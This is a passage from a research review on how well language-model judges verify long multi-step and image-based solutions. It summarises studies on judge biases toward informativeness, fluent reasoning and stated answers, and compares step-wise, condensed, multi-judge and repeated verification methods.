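Judges also give high marks to solutions with missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and had judges rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. After the largest deletion, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, while the reference rating was 2.2. The reference rating came from GPT-4.1, not from a human, and GPT-4.1 was given the deleted steps. When it was given only the shortened solution, its average rating was 2.95. A preference for longer solutions can't explain these high ratings, because deleting steps makes a solution shorter.

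Madiraju found a similar weakness in four smaller judges, with up to 26 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. They accepted between 78% and 99% of solutions with a required step deleted. But their task was to decide whether the answer followed, and a judge that can fill in the missing step itself may reasonably accept the solution. The largest judge rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. A judge can check an invented fact because it is in the text, but it has to reconstruct the argument to notice a missing step.

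### Judging by informativeness

A judge that does not check the evidence has to base its verdict on something else. Zou and colleagues identify informativeness as one such substitute for vision-language judges. They define it as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy when the better answer is more informative minus its accuracy when the better answer is less informative.

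A judge's image reliance score is its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. This score was below 3 points for all six judges on one benchmark and below 5 on another. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o chose the better answer in 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it.

The judges' low reliance on images is partly due to the test itself. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge could do well by always choosing that answer. GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of these pairs but in only 26.3% of the others. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups, judges that had scored above 65% dropped to around 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

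When asked the question directly, the judges often answered correctly but then chose the response that contradicted their own answer, so misreading the image doesn't fully explain their errors. To make use of this ability, Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both responses against the image, merge the corrections into one text, and compare the original responses with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. When the more informative response was the worse one, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

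GPT-4o's informativeness bias was 59.0 points on the original pairs and still 44.6 points on pairs of nearly equal length. Some of the apparent length bias in other tests, such as GPT-4.1's preference for the longer solution in M-JudgeBench's mixed-length pairs, may therefore be a preference for detail. But the answers in this study were replies to questions about images, so it is unclear how strongly the bias affects judges when they check multi-step solutions.

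### Persuasion by fluent reasoning

A worked solution gives a judge more to check than a bare answer, but it also makes a wrong answer look better supported. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges decide whether final answers were correct, first with the solver's reasoning hidden and then with it visible. The next table covers 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of them right. The rates are calculated from the published shares of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and each cell shows the change from hidden to visible reasoning.

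| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

Seeing the reasoning behind answers led Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, to accept 86% of the wrong ones instead of half. One wrong answer misidentified the girl in a Green Day video. Its reasoning started from a false association and built a consistent story on it, much as the chart solution builds on the misread bar.

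Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use the reasoning more selectively. With the reasoning visible, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more wrong answers and its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. Its accuracy rose mainly because most of the answers were wrong, which favours a stricter judge. Its informedness fell. Strong judges can be misled too, since every judge accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger solver than Qwen3-8B.

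The researchers also tested fluency directly by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the statements at the beginning and to 39.2% with them at the end. Since 44.8% of the answers in this sample were right, GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the right answers when the statements came at the beginning. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0%.

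This experiment lengthens the text, but it shows the effect of disrupted reasoning more than of length. Testing judges by padding solutions can also mislead, because obviously irrelevant padding can cause false alarms that natural, fluent padding might not. The judges had to answer immediately, without writing out a check, so a critic that works through the steps might be less easily swayed in either direction.

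### How weak grounding could depend on length

Weak grounding would lower accuracy on longer solutions if they contained more claims to check. Suppose a judge reads each visual premise correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would then read every premise correctly in 74% of solutions with ten premises and 40% of solutions with thirty. In practice, errors cluster on difficult images, so the decline should be slower. A long solution may also reuse the same few facts from the figure, in which case it has barely more premises than a short one.

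EVPV could lose sensitivity as the checklist grows, because the reliability *r* is an average over all its claims. If ε is 0.01 and one claim is unsupported while the rest are fully supported, *r* is 0.22 for three claims, 0.64 for ten and 0.87 for thirty. With the τ and β from the chart example, the weight on visual steps rises from 0.06 to 0.80 and then 0.97, so with thirty claims the misreading would hardly affect the score. Wang and colleagues give no results by number of claims, so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

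C2-Faith has a little direct evidence on length. In the single-step task, solutions in which o4-mini caught the error averaged 14.4 steps, and those in which it missed the error averaged 14.8. The averages barely differ, but o4-mini missed only about 36 errors, and the solutions ranged only from 8 to 30 steps. The judge also saw only the steps up to the altered one, so total length overstates how much it had to read.

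*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on much longer texts by having them review scientific papers. Models gave higher scores to longer papers, both when they read the text and when they saw the pages as images. Human reviewers' scores did not rise with length in the same way, which suggests that the longer papers were not simply better. Qwen3-Max similarly overrated the 12,000-token answer that barely addressed its question. Gao and colleagues compared different papers, not longer and shorter versions of the same one, and they measured overall scores instead of the share of errors that the models caught. A model could give a long paper too high a score because it missed the flaws, or because it noticed them but gave more weight to the amount of material.

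## What checking solutions in smaller parts achieves

If judges miss errors in long solutions because there is too much text or too many steps, giving them less to check at once should help. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and each removes only some of the proposed causes.

| Method | What the judge reads in one request | Cause it could remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
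| Judge each step after the steps before it | the solution so far | overlooked steps, later text | accumulating false alarms |
| Judge each step with the whole solution in view | the whole solution | overlooked steps | long input, accumulating false alarms |
| Condense the solution, then check it | a shorter version | long input, irrelevant steps | mistakes in condensing |
| Check the whole solution several times | the whole solution | chance misses | long input, errors the judge always misses |

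### Judging one step at a time

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of checking the same 237 solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, in numbered steps, to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the solutions, 107 contain an error that the model made by itself. In one condition, eight judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read each whole solution and named the first false step. In the other, they judged one step per request, seeing only the question and the steps so far, and a solution failed if the judge rejected any of its steps.

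| Average of eight judges | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First error located | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Checking one step at a time made errors harder to locate. The loss seems to have come from missed errors rather than accumulated false alarms, since the published averages imply that the judges rejected about 35% of sound solutions under both methods. One likely cause is that the judges couldn't see later steps, which may contradict an error or lead to an implausible result. The prompt also told them to treat the earlier steps as already checked, so a judge that missed the first error had reason to approve everything that followed from it.

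The difference in balanced accuracy is small and may be due to chance. If judges failed mainly because they had too many steps to assess at once, checking smaller parts should have clearly improved their accuracy. But these solutions were not very long, with a median of 12.5 steps among those with a wrong answer, so the method might still help with solutions of fifty steps.

ParaStepVerifier, from *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also judges each step in a separate request, but each request includes the later steps. The prompt instructs the judge to decide whether the current step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and to use the later steps only to understand where the argument is going. It also lists types of error to look for, such as circular reasoning and guessing a general rule from examples.

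Guo and colleagues tested ParaStepVerifier on solutions to 204 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, and mathematics graduate students graded them. The table shows F1 scores for recognising faulty solutions. The first number in each cell is for a judge that reads the solution once, and the second is for ParaStepVerifier. Both use the same list of error types.

| Judge | All solutions | More than 7 steps | More than 9 steps |
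|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 → 74.3 | 72.2 → 84.9 | 66.7 → 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 65.2 → 71.4 | 60.6 → 72.2 | 44.4 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.1 → 82.6 | 80.0 → 87.2 | 85.7 → 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.8 → 83.4 | 83.3 → 85.0 | 66.7 → 85.7 |

Checking solutions in smaller parts helped all four judges more on solutions with over seven steps than on the whole set. This would be expected if judges overlook single steps in longer solutions. Shorter input can't explain the gain, because every request still contains the whole solution.

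The evidence is limited, though, because the solutions average only five steps and none has more than 13. All eight scores in the last column are consistent with a group with only four faulty solutions. In that case, a rise from 66.7 to 85.7 could mean the judge caught three of them instead of two.

A judge can also raise its F1 score by being stricter. The scores imply that all 62 solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were faulty, so a judge could get a perfect score on them by rejecting them all. QwQ-32B caught 43 of the 62 when it read each solution once and 51 when it checked step by step. In another part of the set, 26 of 56 solutions were faulty. Rejecting all 56 would give an F1 of 63%, higher than the 59% that QwQ-32B reached with ParaStepVerifier.

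For some judges, the list of error types mattered at least as much as dividing the solution into steps. Adding only the list raised QwQ-32B's F1 from 52.9 to 66.7. Without the list, checking step by step helped three of the judges but lowered Gemini's score from 75.9 to 73.7.

ParaStepVerifier cost about 2.6 times as much as a single reading with a plain prompt. With QwQ-32B, it took about 10 hours instead of 8 when the requests ran in parallel, and 24 hours when they ran one after another. The computation needed rises steeply with solution length. A 50-step solution needs ten times as many requests as a 5-step one, and each request is about ten times as long, so the judge processes about a hundred times as much text unless it can reuse earlier processing. Some of the improvement may come from this extra computation, so a fairer comparison would give the whole-solution judge the same amount,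 for example by letting it read the solution several times.

### How the final answer affects verdicts on the steps

A judge that reads the whole solution also reads its final answer, which can change what it reports about the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave judges the correct answer and told them it was right. The share of wrong-answer solutions that the judges caught then rose by 29.9 percentage points. The judges did no better on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, although the prompt included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

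The team then gave seven of the judges 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them that each solution's answer was correct. Their rejection rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no answer to compare against had found the exact location of the first error. The same judge accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

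A false answer that contradicted a sound solution had the opposite effect. The judges' rejection rate for sound solutions rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new rejections they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. Hiding the later steps keeps the conclusion from influencing a judge, but it also removes a useful clue when the conclusion is visibly wrong. This may partly explain why checking one step at a time brought no gain.

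### Condensing a solution before checking it

A long chain of thought contains abandoned attempts and repeated calculations that a judge may not need to read. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Outcome-based Process Verifier, which checks a version without them. A language model first rewrites the chain of thought as a short series of steps that lead to the final answer. The verifier then identifies the first faulty step or reports that there is none. This rewriting should help if irrelevant text or steps make long solutions hard to judge.

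The team trained the verifier in several rounds. In each round, the verifier judged every condensed solution several times, and experts labelled mainly the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed most, for a total of more than 40,000 across all rounds. During reinforcement learning, the verifier lost a point for a wrong verdict on the whole solution. It earned up to a point for correctly rejecting a solution, with less credit the further the step it named as the first error was from the true one.

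On OPV-Bench, a test of about 2,200 solutions, the 32-billion-parameter verifier reached an F1 of 83.1 for recognising sound solutions. Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model, scored 76.3, and the model the verifier was trained from scored 75.5. When a correct rejection also had to identify the exact faulty step, the verifier scored 74.7, Qwen3-Max-Preview 67.3 and the starting model 71.1.

These gains are evidence that the training helps, but not that condensing does. The other models also judged condensed solutions, so longer input can't explain their lower scores. Measuring the effect of condensing would require giving the same verifier the full and condensed versions of each solution. On ProcessBench, whose solutions are already brief, OPV had no advantage (it scored 93.8 and gpt-oss-120b scored 94.2).

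Condensing a solution reduces both its tokens and its steps, so even a clear gain in accuracy would not show which of the two had been the problem. It requires one extra rewrite, but the verifier then has much less text to process. Wu and colleagues point out that shorter solutions are also easier for human experts to label.

The main risk is that the rewrite no longer matches the original. A model that condenses a solution could correct a mistake without mentioning it, or leave out the faulty passage, and the verifier would then approve an argument that the solver never made. If the problem includes an image, the model could also drop a claim about what the image shows, such as the statement in the bar-chart solution that February sales were 60.

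### Checking each step against the image

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while a vision-language model is still writing its solution. At each point, the model proposes three possible next steps, and three judges score each one from 0 to 1. A visual judge assesses whether the image supports the step, a logical judge whether it follows from the earlier steps, and a contextual judge whether it is relevant to the question. The solver and all three judges are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts and no extra training. Because one judge only compares steps with the image, the method directly targets steps that are poorly grounded in the image.

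The method then moves the three scores closer together, but keeps track of how much the judges disagree. If *r*ᵢ is a judge's original score and *m*ᵢ is the average adjusted score of the other two, the judge's adjusted score is

*s*ᵢ = (*m*ᵢ + λᵢ*r*ᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ)

A larger λ keeps a judge closer to its original score. Sinha and colleagues use 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. A step passes if the mean adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores' average distance from that mean is less than 0.1.

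Suppose the visual judge gives the claim "February sales were 60" a score of 0.3, while the other two judges give it 0.9. The adjusted scores are about 0.48, 0.76 and 0.74. Their average of 0.66 is high enough, but their average distance from it, 0.12, is too large, so the step fails. Three original scores of 0.7 would pass, although they have the same average as 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9.

VERDICT raised average accuracy on six tests of image understanding from 66.3% to 70.2%, with gains of 1.6 to 6.0 points on individual tests. Choosing the step with the highest average of the original scores gave 68.7%. Scoring the steps therefore produced more than half of the gain, and the rule about disagreement added about 1.5 points. The procedure took 3.8 times as long as writing a solution without checks.

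The judges need some minimum ability for this to work. With 2-billion-parameter models as judges, accuracy on one test of spatial reasoning was 0.4 points lower than without any checking. Disagreement among the judges also only moderately predicts whether a chain will end in a wrong answer, scoring 0.65 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method fails when all three judges are confidently wrong, which is a serious risk when they and the solver are the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

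These results measure how often the solver reaches the right answer, not how often a judge catches an error in a finished solution. The judges also read all the earlier steps each time and treat them as correct. So VERDICT, like EVPV for finished solutions, is evidence that separate checks against the image can help. It does not show that they help more when solutions are long.

### Repeating the check

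A judge can also read the whole solution more than once. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used this method to produce proofs for the 2025 IMO. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks the proof step by step and lists the problems it finds. An optional review removes any that seem mistaken, and the model revises the proof and checks it again. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

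Suppose each check misses 30% of faulty proofs and rejects 10% of sound ones, and a proof must pass all five checks to be accepted. If the checks were independent, a faulty proof would be accepted with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and a sound proof would be rejected with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The table compares this rule with a majority vote.

| Rule | Faulty proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Informedness |
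|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Accept if all five checks pass | 0.24% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Accept if at least three of five pass | 16% | 0.9% | 0.83 |

Requiring five passes makes the judge much stricter but no better at telling faulty proofs from sound ones. This strictness suits the pipeline because a false alarm usually leads only to another revision, while a missed error ends up in the final proof. Rejecting 41% of sound solutions would do far more harm in training or in a test that grades each solution once.

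Repeated checks are not independent in practice, because some errors are harder for a given judge to detect than others. Suppose the judge never detects the error in 20% of faulty proofs and misses it 12.5% of the time in the rest. One check still misses 30% of faulty proofs overall, but five checks miss 20%, not the 0.24% expected if checks were independent. False alarms can also repeat if the judge always flags a particular valid step, in which case fewer sound proofs would fail than the 41% expected from independent checks.

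A judge is likely to repeat its mistakes when it checks a solution again, partly because the same model reads the same text each time. Huang and Yang also ran two of their three models at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness between checks. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a mistake that the judge tends to make in its own solution can affect every check. Misreadings of images also recur from run to run. Revising a proof until it passes leaves in place the errors that the judge doesn't notice.

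The pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an outside evaluation where each model picked the best of 32 attempts, the same models scored 21% to 38%. The improvement can't be credited to the five checks alone, because the pipeline also gives the solver more thinking tokens. Gemini's limit of 32,768 thinking tokens per request was too small for a typical IMO problem, and the second stage gave the model another full allowance.

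Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier was wrong. They report from long use that it seldom misses a critical error, and that running it a few more times will very likely catch one it missed. More often, it flags gaps that mathematicians would consider trivial. Even if they are right, repeating the check doesn't shorten the input or reduce the number of steps, so it doesn't show whether length caused the misses.

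### Training on short and long solutions

Training can improve a judge without the need to divide solutions into parts. Chen and colleagues trained the M-Judger models on pairs of solutions to image problems. For each problem, a model explored many series of steps, which gave short and long solutions with both right and wrong answers. Some pairs contain solutions of similar length. Others match a short correct solution with a long wrong one, or a long correct solution with a short wrong one, so a judge can't do well just by preferring one length.

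The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on M-JudgeBench. The first column covers pairs whose members are similar in length, and the second covers pairs whose members differ greatly in length.

| Training | Similar length | Different length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 24.7% |
| 142,000 existing pairs | 64.6% | 26.2% |
| The same, plus 13,000 new pairs | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Existing pairs, then reinforcement learning that includes the new pairs | 67.5% | 44.5% |

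The third row is the fairest test of the new pairs because it involves little other training. Across six models, the new pairs raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.2 points on solutions of similar length and by 8 to 23 points on those of different length. Training seems to correct a preference for one length much more easily than it corrects weak checking. Reinforcement learning improved the results further, but it also involved more training on existing pairs.

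The second column is below 50% because it includes the 960 pairs with a bare correct answer, which judges rarely choose. Some of the gain must come from these pairs. Even a judge that was right on all 650 other pairs would need to choose at least 67 bare answers to reach 44.5%, and the untrained model chose about 26. The first column combines pairs of short solutions with pairs of long ones, so the gain there could come from either.

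### Errors that survive a closer check

Some steps are wrong only because of something stated elsewhere. One question in Yeadon and colleagues' set asks which properties of a violin change when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last property listed, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The solution answers "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the amplitude is a different item in the list. The answer is still correct, because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too. A judge that read this step without the exact question couldn't tell that it discusses the wrong quantity.

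A judge that sees only the steps so far can't know that a later step will correct an error. Among the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, eight had made the error in an abandoned attempt or repaired it before the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues count these solutions as faulty, and judges that read them in full flagged about 45% of them. OPV's condensing step should remove most such errors, so OPV could accept these solutions. Accepting them is reasonable if the aim is to certify the final argument, but not if it is to find every false claim.

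People also disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of the solutions, and AI models separately labeled all of them through a debate. When both groups named a faulty step in the same solution, they chose the same step only 51.4% of the time. So when a judge seems to locate an error wrongly, the correct location is sometimes disputable.

Checking a solution in parts helps less when the solver is stronger, because a stronger solver's later steps tend to follow consistently from an early mistake, such as an overlooked case. Each later step passes a check against the steps before it, so dividing the solution gives the judge few additional chances to notice the mistake. The overlooked case may not appear in any step, so a judge can approve every step of an incomplete proof.

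Zhou and colleagues found that judges reading whole solutions were of little use for filtering the output of strong solvers. When GPT-4o removed the Qwen2.5-72B solutions it considered wrong, the accuracy of the rest rose by at most about 10 points, and the much smaller judge Qwen2.5-7B raised it by nearly as much. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, even for judges that were better at solving problems themselves.
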